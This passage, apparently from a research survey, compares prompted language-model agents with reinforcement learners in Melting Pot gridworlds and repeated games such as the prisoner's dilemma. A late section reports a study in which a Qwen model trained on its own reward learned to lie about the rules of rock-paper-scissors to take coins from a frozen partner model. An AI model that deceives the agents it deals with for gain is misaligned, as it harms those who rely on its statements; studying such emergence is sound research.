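In Gallego's experiments, a language model wrote one program that moved every agent. In other studies, each agent has its own language model, which chooses that agent's actions during play. Most of these studies use Melting Pot, the suite of gridworlds that Leibo and colleagues built to test reinforcement learners, and some put trained agents in the same game. Scores in these games depend both on how well an agent moves and on how it treats the others.

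### From pixels to text and from goals to steps

A reinforcement learner in Melting Pot receives an image and chooses one small action at a time, such as a step forward or a turn. A language model needs help with both the image and the actions. Cross and colleagues cut the image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, one per grid cell. A program compares each patch with examples the researchers labelled by hand to identify whether the cell holds an agent, a resource, a wall or nothing. It then lists the coordinates of everything the agent can see.

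Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, first gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Commons Harvest map as a grid of symbols, but the models had trouble reasoning about positions from it. The researchers switched to sentences that give each object's coordinates and, for an apple, the tree it grows on. The text also gives the number of apples left on the visible part of each tree, which matters because a tree dies when somebody takes its last apple. An agent that sees only pixels has to learn to pick out this information.

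Cross and colleagues' agent, Hypothetical Minds, uses a planner to turn GPT-4's decisions into movements. GPT-4 sets a goal, such as collecting boxes of one colour, and breaks it into commands, usually three to six. One command moves the agent to a given square. Another keeps it near a square and fires its beam when the other player appears. A standard search algorithm finds the shortest route around the walls, and a program converts the route into single steps.

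Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, show how much depends on the planner. They had seven copies of a model with 4 billion weights play Cleanup, with one letter for each basic action. In one example, an agent fired its cleaning beam west, into the sand, although its prompt stated that it was facing west and that the nearest dirt was to the north. Over 5,250 decisions, the agents fired the cleaning beam 95.8 per cent of the time and did nothing the rest of the time. They never turned or moved, and they collected no apples.

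A group of free-riders who never clean would also collect nothing, but these agents tried to clean almost constantly. They did so even when no dirt was in view, so their attempts aren't good evidence of willingness to cooperate either. Mao and Perrault think the model chose the action simply because its name suggested cleaning.

The researchers then replaced the letters for basic actions with a menu of tasks, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and had a planner handle the movement. With no training, the same model went from collecting 0 to 76.6 apples per episode in Commons Harvest, about four-fifths of what it collected after they trained it on the game. Its initial failure there was therefore mostly due to trouble moving. In Cleanup, it still collected nothing, perhaps because all seven copies of the model chose the same job. If the interface explanation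 is right, a planner should close much of the gap in scores, but it did so in only one of the two games.

### Trained and prompted agents in a damaged orchard

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of agent in Commons Harvest. Each reinforcement learner had its own neural network, trained with PPO, and earned 1 point per apple. Training lasted 1.28 million steps, compared with the billion Leibo and colleagues used. The prompted agents ran on GPT-4, with added modules for memory, planning and reflection. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of agents in the orchard, which matters because larger groups strip it faster.

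The researchers measured how well each group coped with two kinds of disruption:

- Apples vanish. This happens one, two or three times per episode, and each apple disappears with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Every tree keeps at least one apple. The combinations make nine scenarios.
- Two bots that harvest without restraint join the group for a short, medium or long stay, which makes three more scenarios.

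They ran each game with and without the disruption and tracked four measures: apples per agent, living trees per agent, how equally the agents ate, and how hungry they were. For one measure and one disruption, the resilience score is

J = (tᵢ + F × Δt_f + G × Δt_r) / (tᵢ + Δt_f + Δt_r)

Here tᵢ is the time of the disruption, Δt_f is the time from the disruption to the measure's lowest point, and Δt_r is the time from the lowest point to the end of the recovery period. F compares the disrupted group with the same kind of group left undisturbed during the decline, and G makes the same comparison during the recovery. A score of 1 means the disruption made no difference.

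Take some made-up numbers. Apples vanish at step 250, the stock is lowest at step 350, and the recovery period ends at step 500. If the group has 60 per cent of the normal stock during the decline and 80 per cent during the recovery, then

J = (250 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.8 × 150) / 500 = 0.86

If the same damage starts at step 50, the score is 230/300, or 0.77. The formula counts every step before the disruption as perfect, so later disruptions look less harmful.

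When there are two disruptions, the researchers average the two scores and multiply the result by 1 plus the change between them. Scores of 0.7 and then 0.8 give 0.75 × 1.1 = 0.825, which is higher than either score. In the opposite order, they give 0.675. The reinforcement learners scored higher after three mild disruptions than after two, which the researchers attribute to this bonus for improvement. Finally, they combine the four measures with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

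The reinforcement learners generally scored higher when apples vanished. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the learners' training, which included episodes with many different numbers of apples. The language models had no such practice, picked the apples quickly and eventually lost all the trees. The researchers conclude that the language models did not fully understand how picking depletes the orchard.

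When bots joined, the language models scored higher in all three scenarios. After the bots left, the apple stock in the language models' orchard moved back towards its normal course, while the reinforcement learners went on eating as before. The researchers take this as a sign that the language models adapted to the bots' behaviour. But the bots in the language-model games moved only half the time. If one round of those games corresponds to ten steps, as the timing of the other disruptions suggests, the bots made the same number of moves in both versions but took twice as long to make them in the language-model games, which gave the language models more time to respond.

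Another problem is that each kind of agent is compared only with its own baseline. Suppose one group normally has 50 apples left and has 35 after a disruption, while another normally has 10 and ends up with 8. The second group keeps a larger share of its normal stock, 80 per cent against 70, even though its orchard is nearly bare. Bots can't do much extra harm to an orchard that the agents would have stripped anyway, which may have helped the language models' scores.

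### Language models beside people and trained bots

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) fixed the baseline problem by measuring every group against the same reference values. It compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, with and without a way to talk. The apples vanished in the same nine patterns as before, but a trained bot that over-harvested was now present throughout. People scored higher than the language models. Being able to talk helped people slightly and the models much more, but not enough for the models to catch up.

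People and language models collected apples at a similar rate. This is good evidence that the language models could find their way around, since an agent that gets lost should collect apples more slowly. The researchers suggest that people left the last apples on the trees and the language models took them. The language models usually emptied the orchard before step 250, so only people played a longer version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth, in which about 60 per cent of the trees survived.

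Mosquera and colleagues had two language-model agents share an orchard with two bots, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to harvest greedily and attack. The language models made two moves for every one by the bots but still earned less on average, so a lack of moves doesn't explain the gap. The language models spent more time exploring or walking elsewhere, while the bots went straight for any apple they could see. In half of the ten runs, at least one language model earned more than one of the bots.

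This experiment does not show which kind of agent was more careful with the trees, because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, the language models took the last apple more often than the bots did, but the caption of the matching chart gives the opposite result.

A separate test without bots is more informative about willingness to cooperate. Mosquera and colleagues told some groups to be cooperative, told others to be selfish, and gave the rest no personality. The cooperative groups earned the least, so anyone judging by reward alone would have mistaken them for the selfish ones. They rarely used the beam that removes another agent for five steps, even when an agent was over-harvesting or too many agents crowded around one tree. When the nearest apple was the last on its tree, agents in all groups moved towards it about equally often. The instruction to cooperate therefore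 made the agents less aggressive but no more careful with the trees.

### Hypothetical Minds in the prisoner's dilemma

Melting Pot also has a gridworld version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players walk around collecting green boxes, which stand for cooperation, and red boxes, which stand for defection. When one hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs that depend on the mix of boxes each carries. The underlying payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a player with four green boxes and one red box meets a player with only green boxes, the first gets 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 points and the second gets 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

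Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds against ten kinds of partner. This agent writes down guesses about its partner's strategy and keeps those that predict well. They compared it with three simpler GPT-4 agents that use the same planner. ReAct reasons before it acts, Reflexion also reviews its own results, and PlanReAct first makes a general plan. They also compared it with two reinforcement learners, PPO and OPRE. OPRE has one part that picks a general response to the other player and another that carries it out. The OPRE results come from an earlier Melting Pot paper.

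The table gives the average reward per episode over all ten partners, and the reward against two of them.

| Agent | All ten partners | Constant defector | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat ÷ defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRE (trained) | 48.8 | 34.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 40.8 | 21.9 | 52.5 | 2.4 |
| ReAct | 39.2 | 24.0 | 35.8 | 1.5 |
| PlanReAct | 37.8 | 22.5 | 42.2 | 1.9 |
| Reflexion | 37.7 | 22.1 | 33.9 | 1.5 |
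| PPO (trained) | 16.4 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 1.7 |

Hypothetical Minds did best among the language-model agents, though only slightly better than ReAct on average. OPRE earned the most overall, and it earned more than Hypothetical Minds against eight of the ten partners. PPO, which also learned from reward, came last against every partner, so training alone does not explain OPRE's lead.

Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collects boxes more efficiently. GPT-4 often sent its agent across the map for boxes when others were near its starting point. The results against the constant defector support this. The defector carries only red boxes, which gives the other player at most 1 point per encounter, so OPRE must have had at least about 35 encounters per episode to earn 34.5. The four language-model agents, which share a planner, all earned between 21.9 and 24.0, as expected if movement limited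 their scores.

The last column roughly estimates reward per encounter with tit-for-tat, assuming that each agent defects against the defector and meets both partners equally often. Steady mutual defection would give 1, steady cooperation would give 3, and taking turns exploiting each other would give 2.5. OPRE's value of 1.1 suggests that it mostly ended up in mutual defection with a partner that would have cooperated. It also earned only 36.3 and 38.1 against two partners that play versions of grim trigger.

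Hypothetical Minds earned far more against tit-for-tat, even though it collected more slowly. Its value of 2.4 could include some turn-taking, but Cross and colleagues report that it cooperated more consistently than the other language-model agents and forgave enough to avoid cycles of retaliation. It earned less with the two partners that never forgive, at 31.6 and 27.8. OPRE's higher total therefore seems to come from faster play rather than better cooperation.

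According to the paper's abstract, Hypothetical Minds significantly improves on earlier language-model and reinforcement-learning agents in competitive, mixed-motive and collaborative games. But OPRE did better in the prisoner's dilemma, the only mixed-motive game in the study. The lead over reinforcement learning is first given in the introduction as three of the four environments, which matches the results, but later as all four.

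### The newest models still empty the orchard

GPT-4 is now an old model, and better spatial reasoning could have changed these results. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in extended versions of Cleanup and Commons Harvest with partly hidden rules. Agents have to find out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste in Cleanup, and which apples are worth most and which grow back fastest in Commons Harvest.

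Five copies of a model played five trials of up to 400 steps each on the same map. They could keep notes between trials but could not talk to each other. At each step, each copy chose one action based on a text description that included every action's immediate effect, which should make errors like firing into the sand less likely.

Opus 5.5 did best in both games. In the orchard, every model earned more than a simple program that eats apples as soon as it can, but only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were clearly better than the program. Even so, every team eventually ate all the apples. In the cleaning game, the agents learned nearly all the tool rules they would ever learn within two trials. Several models did worse in later trials, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain the decline. Guo and colleagues found that fewer and fewer agents cleaned.

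In teams that mixed different models, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean enough for everyone, although it earned less by doing so. One cooperative agent could not save the orchard, because another agent may take any apple it leaves on the tree.

These results suggest that navigation is no longer the main obstacle for the best models. They don't show how the models compare with trained agents, because the greedy program follows fixed rules.

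### Measuring skill and willingness separately

Suppose three agents each collect 40 apples in 1,000 steps. The first often moves past apples it was trying to pick. The second moves well but acts only on every fourth step. The third takes 40 apples in the first 200 steps and then has none left to collect. Their rewards are identical, but only the third has harmed the group. An experimenter would need other measures to tell them apart.

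| Possible cause of a low score | Measure |
|---|---|
| Poor navigation | Steps taken compared with the shortest route, and share of actions with no effect |
| Slow action rate | Number of moves per agent, and reward per move |
| Over-harvesting | Share of last apples taken when within reach, and number of trees still alive |
| Free-riding in Cleanup | Share of decisions to clean when both cleaning and picking are possible |
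| Defection in the prisoner's dilemma | Share of cooperative choices per encounter |

Opposite choices can also produce the same total reward. OPRE earned 102.5 points per episode against a partner that nearly always cooperates. It could have earned this by cooperating in about 34 encounters at 3 points each, or by defecting in about 20 encounters at 5 points each. The share of cooperative choices per encounter would distinguish these cases, and it doesn't depend on how fast an agent plays. Comparing the two kinds of agent on this measure requires the same partners for both, since a low share is sensible against a constant defector.

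Reward can also fail to reflect improvements. When Mao and Perrault trained their models in Commons Harvest, the group's reward barely rose, but many more patches of apples survived.

Navigation errors can affect even the share of cooperative choices. An agent on its way to a green box may have to walk over a red one, and then it carries a partly defecting mix into the next encounter. The planner in Hypothetical Minds avoids this where it can, but GPT-4 often picked destinations that it could not reach without collecting other boxes. Cross and colleagues prompt the model to name its target boxes before it moves, so researchers can compare that goal with the agent's inventory. The goal is evidence of willingness to cooperate, and the difference between the goal and the inventory is a measure of skill at moving. OPRE doesn't output a goal, so a red box in its inventory could be deliberate or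 accidental.

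## Adapting within a conversation without changing weights

A prompted model can change its play during a game by using the history in its context. Llama 2, for instance, stopped cooperating with a constant defector within five to ten rounds. If this in-context adaptation can substitute for reward training, a model's lack of training on the game matters less than the optimisation explanation suggests.

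| | Prompted model | Independent Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A few rounds, or one sentence | Often many thousands of rounds |
| After the game | The effect disappears unless someone saves the text | The table remains |
| Exploration | Only if the model happens to try something new | Random moves at a set rate |
| What drives the change | Anything it infers from the history, including the partner's intentions | The reward it receives |

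The last row matters a lot when a partner first defects. A language model can treat the defection as a mistake or a betrayal. In Akata and colleagues' study, GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that players make mistakes. A Q-learner that cooperated in that round gets a payoff of 0 instead of 3 and adjusts its Q-table by the same amount whatever the reason for the defection.

### How Hypothetical Minds learns about a partner

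Hypothetical Minds, which earned more than the other agents against tit-for-tat in the gridworld prisoner's dilemma, makes this kind of inference explicit. GPT-4 does the guessing and predicting, and an ordinary program keeps score. Cross and colleagues describe a repeating cycle:

1. GPT-4 reads a log of past encounters and writes a guess about the partner's strategy, such as "copies my last move". It also sees its best earlier guesses, so it can refine them.
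2. GPT-4 predicts the partner's next move separately under each of the leading guesses.
3. After the encounter, the program gives each guess a reward r of 1 if its prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong.
4. The program updates the value V of each guess: V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V).
5. Once a guess reaches a value of 0.7, GPT-4 bases its plans on it until the value falls below 0.7 again. If no guess has reached 0.7, GPT-4 uses the newest one.

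A guess starts with a value of zero, which rises to 0.3, 0.51, 0.657 and then 0.760 if it keeps predicting correctly, so it needs four correct predictions in a row to reach the threshold. One wrong prediction then reduces 0.760 to 0.232. Even a value of 1 would fall to 0.4, so a single error always takes a guess below the threshold. This lets the agent drop an outdated guess quickly if the partner changes strategy.

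The formula is the Q-learner's update without the term for future rewards. But here each value is attached to a guess about the partner, and the reward is for accurate prediction, so a guess can gain value while the agent loses points. The game's payoffs matter only when GPT-4 plans its next move. At a learning rate of 0.3, two updates move a value halfway to its target. The same change takes seventeen updates at 0.04, the rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues' Q-learners reached by an entry's hundredth update.

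Correct predictions don't always identify the partner. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and the agent has two guesses about it. The agent cooperates until it tries defecting.

| Partner's move | Value of "always cooperates" | Value of "copies my last move" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates four times, each time after the agent cooperated | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Defects, after the agent defected | 0.232 | 0.832 |

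Until an agent defects, it cannot tell a partner that always cooperates from one that copies its moves. A selfish agent should exploit the first and keep cooperating with the second. Defecting to find out risks ending the cooperation, and if the partner plays grim trigger, a single defection ends it permanently. An agent that infers strategies therefore still has to explore, much as a Q-learner does.

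### Simple patterns that models miss

Hypothetical Minds can only score guesses that its language model generates. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) tested it in rock-paper-scissors against seven programs, each of which followed a fixed pattern 90 per cent of the time. With GPT-4o, it won 74 to 77 per cent of rounds against the programs with simple patterns, except one that repeated its opponent's last move, as tit-for-tat does.

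People easily noticed the copying, but GPT-4o often guessed that the program was playing whatever would beat its last move, and did worse than chance. When run on Llama 3, Hypothetical Minds did well against this program. GPT-4o also beat chance when it answered without writing out any reasoning, so its reasoning seems to have stopped it from using a pattern that it could otherwise use.

When the researchers gave Hypothetical Minds a description of the opponent's strategy, it won more than 80 per cent of rounds against six of the seven programs. Its main weakness was therefore in guessing the strategy correctly.

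Models may also be able to look for patterns in an opponent's play but not do so when they choose one move at a time. Willis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote strategies that searched for such patterns, and that the resulting code could detect simple ones. All of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### When cooperation breaks down

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examines how a model's view of its opponent changes as it reasons. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 50 games against each of five fixed opponents, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Games lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt showed only the last ten and gave the chance of another round as 70 per cent. The researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model to identify its opponent and choose a move.

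| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after reasoning | Chose the best move, before → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's choices against every opponent except tit-for-tat. The good results against the random player and grim trigger are weak evidence of understanding, because defecting is always best against a random player and is best against grim trigger once it has started punishing.

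In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final identification of its opponent was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning. As mutual defections filled the history, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector. Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same with either opponent, so the model could no longer tell them apart from the visible history.

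Cooperating once would show the model whether its opponent plays tit-for-tat or always defects. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, continued mutual defection has an expected total of 1/0.3, or about 3.3 points. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns 0 now and 3 in every later round, for an expected total of 7. If the opponent always defects, cooperating once reduces the expected total to 2.3. Cooperating is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 21 per cent. The model's average estimate of that chance was still 43 per cent in the last ten rounds, but the games had split into two groups. In the group where the estimate had collapsed, the model had no reason to cooperate.

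A Q-learner that moves at random in a tenth of rounds cooperates by chance about once every twenty rounds, and it can learn from the other player's response. A prompted model can follow a similar rule if it plans in advance for mutual defection. Some of the strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for Willis and colleagues detected a run of mutual defection and then tried cooperating.

Tit-for-tat defects only after the model has defected, so these games don't test whether a model forgives a betrayal. *Tracking Representations* cites earlier work for the claim that trust is hard to restore after a partner's betrayal. Akata and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though from a much older model. GPT-4 defected nine times in a row after its partner defected once. Q-learners that have settled on Pavlov return to cooperation after one round.

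### Practice games in the prompt

A prompted model can benefit from earlier games only through text. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tried to pass on experience this way. Groups of four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, played a ten-round public-goods game with punishment. Some groups first played up to three kinds of three-round practice game. After each practice stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the prompts for the next stage.

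| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| One practice game, with lessons | 199.0 |
| Three practice games in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
| Three practice games in the planned order, with lessons | 153.6 |
| The same three games, with generic advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

The full course of practice lowered payoffs by 27 per cent. One DeepSeek-V3 agent defected in the first round of the final game because it followed a lesson that mutual defection would dominate. The lesson was reasonable for a three-round prisoner's dilemma but poor for a ten-round game with punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62 per cent of the reasoning they examined from the full course, compared with less than 5 per cent under generic advice. They acknowledge that their choice of practice games may be to blame, because the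 course began with short games that reward defection.

The result for the group with generic advice is puzzling. If the lessons were the only text carried forward, its agents differed from the unprepared ones only in having been told things like "Consider your options carefully", yet they earned 39 more tokens. In a separate test of messages between players, groups without messages earned only 184.4 in what appears to be the same game. Because results vary this much between similar conditions, the drops of 6 and 14 per cent are weak evidence, though the 27 per cent drop is harder to dismiss.

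### Learning from payoffs alone

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, gave prompted models, mainly GPT-4, nearly the same task as an independent learner. The models didn't see the payoff table. After each round, a program told each player what each of its possible actions would have earned, whereas a Q-learner finds this out only for the action it took.

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the other players' moves held fixed. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the player counts as a "no-regret" learner. GPT-4 mostly passed this test in repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma, and often had lower regret than two standard learning algorithms.

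In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a player's regret per round can approach zero only if their share of cooperative moves does too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each cooperative move adds 2 to regret if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation earn 30 points, while defecting against the same ten moves would have earned 50, so the regret is 20. This calculation holds the other player's moves fixed, so it doesn't account for retaliation.

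GPT-4's low regret therefore implies that it learned to defect most of the time. In Akata and colleagues' games, however, it cooperated with a copy of itself for all ten rounds. The two studies differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that Akata and colleagues explained the rules, while Park and colleagues gave only payoffs. A prompted model may behave much more like an independent learner when both receive similar information.

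This learning also had limits. The researchers couldn't rule out that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds when an adversary always assigned the higher loss to the action GPT-4 was more likely to choose, or when the better action alternated, with some noise.

### Predicting one move or planning ahead

In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing the partner's next move does not help an agent sustain cooperation, because defecting earns more in that round whatever the partner does. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, distinguishes agents that predict only the next move from agents that infer the partner's whole strategy and compare plans for the rest of the game. Agents that predict only the next move can at best reach an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Kang proves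 that the second kind eventually plays close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, with no change to its weights.

The proof doesn't guarantee cooperation, since always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. It also applies only if the partner's true strategy is among those the agent considers, a condition Hypothetical Minds failed to meet against the copying program. Kang tested the idea with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in games of at least 200 rounds and reports that the results agreed with the theory. The prompts supplied labelled strategies, so the model had to recognise a strategy but didn't have to come up with the candidates itself.

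### Networks trained to adapt

Other neural networks can read the history too. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks that took the full history of the current game as input. Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Pavlov is no more stable with these payoffs than with 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the choice of payoffs doesn't make cooperation easier for learners that remember only one round.

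Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy that responded only to the previous round. The networks weren't told which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other under two training methods, one of which was ordinary independent learning on each agent's own reward.

Cooperation disappeared when the researchers removed the fixed strategies from training. It also disappeared when they told each network who its partner was. Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, which they tested separately:

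1. Varied partners teach a network to work out whom it is facing and change its play to suit them within the game.
2. A partner can exploit such a network by making cooperation only just worthwhile. Suppose the partner cooperates 70 per cent of the time after the network cooperates, and never after it defects. Always cooperating earns the network 0.4 a round and its partner 1.3, while always defecting earns both of them 0. The network does best by accepting the unequal deal.
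3. When two networks that have learned this kind of extortion meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Further training strengthens the change until both cooperate.

The third step was less reliable with ordinary independent learning, where some pairs later returned to defecting. The networks are tiny compared with language models, so it is unclear whether the same process would work in a large model.

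How a network uses the history depends on its training. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) shows mathematically that training a very small network to minimise regret can produce a rule that responds to the average of past outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a rule favours defection because it does not account for how the partner will react.

### Fixed weights or prior

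Weis and colleagues froze a network after training, and it still adapted to its partner during a game, so fixed weights don't prevent fast adaptation. How an agent adapts depends on what it learned beforehand. GPT-4o and Llama 3 both had fixed weights in the rock-paper-scissors games, but only Llama 3 recognised the copying when both wrote out their reasoning. The prior therefore affects not only the first move but also which strategies a model considers, how it interprets a defection and whether it ever offers cooperation again.

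Fixed weights matter more between games than within one. A model that mistakes tit-for-tat for a constant defector is just as likely to do so in a new game, unless someone adds a useful lesson to its prompt. A learner that updates its weights can correct the mistake over many games if it explores enough to discover it.

The frozen network was also exploitable. A new network trained against it learned to extort it, and the frozen network could not learn to resist. A prompted model may have the same weakness when it plays many separate games against a partner that is still learning, because the partner can keep improving while the model starts every game the same way.

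## Language models trained on the game's own reward

A language model trained on a game's reward starts with the same knowledge and habits learned from text as a prompted model, but it also gets practice at the game. The optimisation explanation predicts that its cooperation will disappear during training, while the inheritance explanation predicts that some of it will survive.

Piche and colleagues released the main study of this question in November 2025 and later revised it. They trained open models with 4 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

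### Three games with two players

Each game lasts ten rounds.

- The iterated prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt leaves out the game's name and calls the moves A and B.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Both can see what each item is worth to each of them, and these values change every round. Each player requests an amount of every item. If the requests for an item add up to more than ten, the program divides it in proportion to them. Cooperating means leaving each item to the player who values it more.
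- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then requests coins. The program reveals the hands and requests before the next round.

The temptation in Trust-and-Split is small. Suppose a cooperative player requests all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one, while a greedy player always requests ten. If each player wins half the time, the players average the following points per round.

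| | Other cooperates | Other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 25 |
| Be greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

A player gains only 2.5 points by being greedy, but two greedy players each earn 22.5 points less than they would if both cooperated. Under the condition given earlier, Pavlov can sustain cooperation here at any discount factor above 0.11, and the researchers trained with 0.96. In their prisoner's dilemma, no discount factor is high enough for Pavlov to sustain cooperation. If learners become greedy in both games, an unusually strong temptation can't be the only reason.

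### How the training works

The training method is a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers from the same model. The first version of the paper calls the method multi-agent RLOO. One training step works like this:

1. Two copies of the model play a batch of games. The games are in groups, and every game in a group has the same random seed, so the players get the same hands or item values.
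2. For each round, the program adds up the player's payoff from that round and its discounted payoffs from later rounds.
3. It subtracts the average of the same total in the other games of the group. The result is the advantage of what the model did in that round.
4. If the advantage is positive, the program changes the weights so that every token the model wrote in that round becomes more likely. If it is negative, those tokens become less likely.
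5. The updated model plays the next batch.

Suppose a group has four games, and their totals from the first round onwards are 22, 15, 17 and 12. Each game's advantage is its total minus the average of the other three, which is about 22 − 14.7 = +7.3 for the first game and 12 − 18 = −6 for the last. The first game's opening move therefore becomes more likely and the last game's less likely.

The shared seed matters most in Trust-and-Split, where a player with a winning hand usually earns more whatever it does. Comparing games with the same hands removes the effect of that luck.

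Training changes only a set of added weights, about 0.1 per cent of the model's total. The update has no term for how the partner learns, so this is independent learning, like the Q-learner's, although both players use the same weights.

The training did little to preserve the models' original behaviour, including any tendency to cooperate. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but Piche and colleagues set it to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and very low in the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also added a small bonus for varied moves.

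### Where independent training ends

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started with an average reward above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and drifted down towards it.

The starting reward is weak evidence of a cooperative prior, because a reward above 1 shows only that the models did not always defect. If both players cooperate with probability p regardless of earlier moves, their average reward is 1 + 3p − p². Random play therefore earns 2.25, and players who cooperate a tenth of the time earn 1.29. The end of training is more informative, because by then the models had lost most of whatever cooperation they started with.

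In the other two games, the models ended up at the reward for mutual greed. The Qwen models rose above it for a while and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to it. The Llama and Gemma models probably didn't know how to play well at first, since two competent cooperators would have earned far more than two greedy players. This partly fits the interface explanation, which predicts that training removes mistakes, but the models were greedy once the mistakes were gone.

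In Split No-Comm, the trained models requested as much as possible of every item, including the ones they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both requested all the coins. Lying would have been pointless because neither player's request depended on the other's message.

The prisoner's dilemma result also holds when the two players have separate weights. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of Gemma 2 models with 2 billion weights as independent learners, using PPO instead of GRPO. Over five seeds, both players ended with a reward of exactly 1.00 per round, so the shared weights in the other study can't have caused the defection.

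### A trained model against a prompted one

Piche and colleagues also put the two kinds of agent in the same game, Trust-and-Split. They trained Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion weights, on its own reward. Its partner was GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights, which stayed frozen and played from a prompt at its low reasoning setting. Over three seeds, Qwen learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B.

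The trained model sometimes lied about which hand beats which, for example claiming that scissors beats rock, and requested most of the coins for itself. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. Its written reasoning focused on arithmetic and did not address whether the other player might be lying.

Such a lie hurts the partner far more than it helps the liar. Suppose the liar has the losing hand and each player would otherwise request ten coins. They would get five each, worth 5 points to the liar and 50 to the partner. If the partner believes it has lost and requests nothing, the liar gets 10 points and the partner gets none. The liar gains 5 points and the partner loses 50, but the training reward includes only the liar's gain.

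The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 nano as the frozen partner. The trained model played badly at first, began to exploit its partner after about 150 training steps, and kept widening the gap. This result is weaker because the researchers ran only one seed, citing the API's cost and rate limits.

The first version of the paper overstates the GPT-5 nano result by presenting it as a sign that even state-of-the-art closed models are vulnerable. GPT-5 nano was the smallest model in its family, and GPT-OSS-120B could do little reasoning. A stronger model, or the same models with more reasoning or a warning about lies, might not have believed that scissors beats rock.

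The Qwen model also had far more opportunity to learn than its partner. With 64 games per batch, it had played close to 10,000 games by step 150, all against the same partner. The partner could learn only from the ten rounds in its prompt. It saw the true hands after each round, so it had some chance to notice the lies, but it began every new game as likely to believe them as before. The frozen networks of Weis and colleagues had the same weakness.

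Qwen had already learned English and rock-paper-scissors from text before its first game, so this experiment doesn't compare a prompted model with an agent trained from scratch. That knowledge made the trained agent a better exploiter, since a learner with random weights could hardly have produced a convincing lie about the rules.

### Adding the other player's advantage

Piche and colleagues then trained models with Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method of Duque and colleagues. The method adds a term to a move's advantage so that a player favours moves that help a partner who has treated it well. In half of the training games, the model played against earlier versions of itself.

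With this term, the average reward in the prisoner's dilemma was 2.96, close to the 3 for mutual cooperation. Without it, the model still played against its earlier versions, but the average reward was 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. Both figures come from three seeds. The comparison is convincing because the runs started from the same model and differed only in this term, which changes how training assigns credit.

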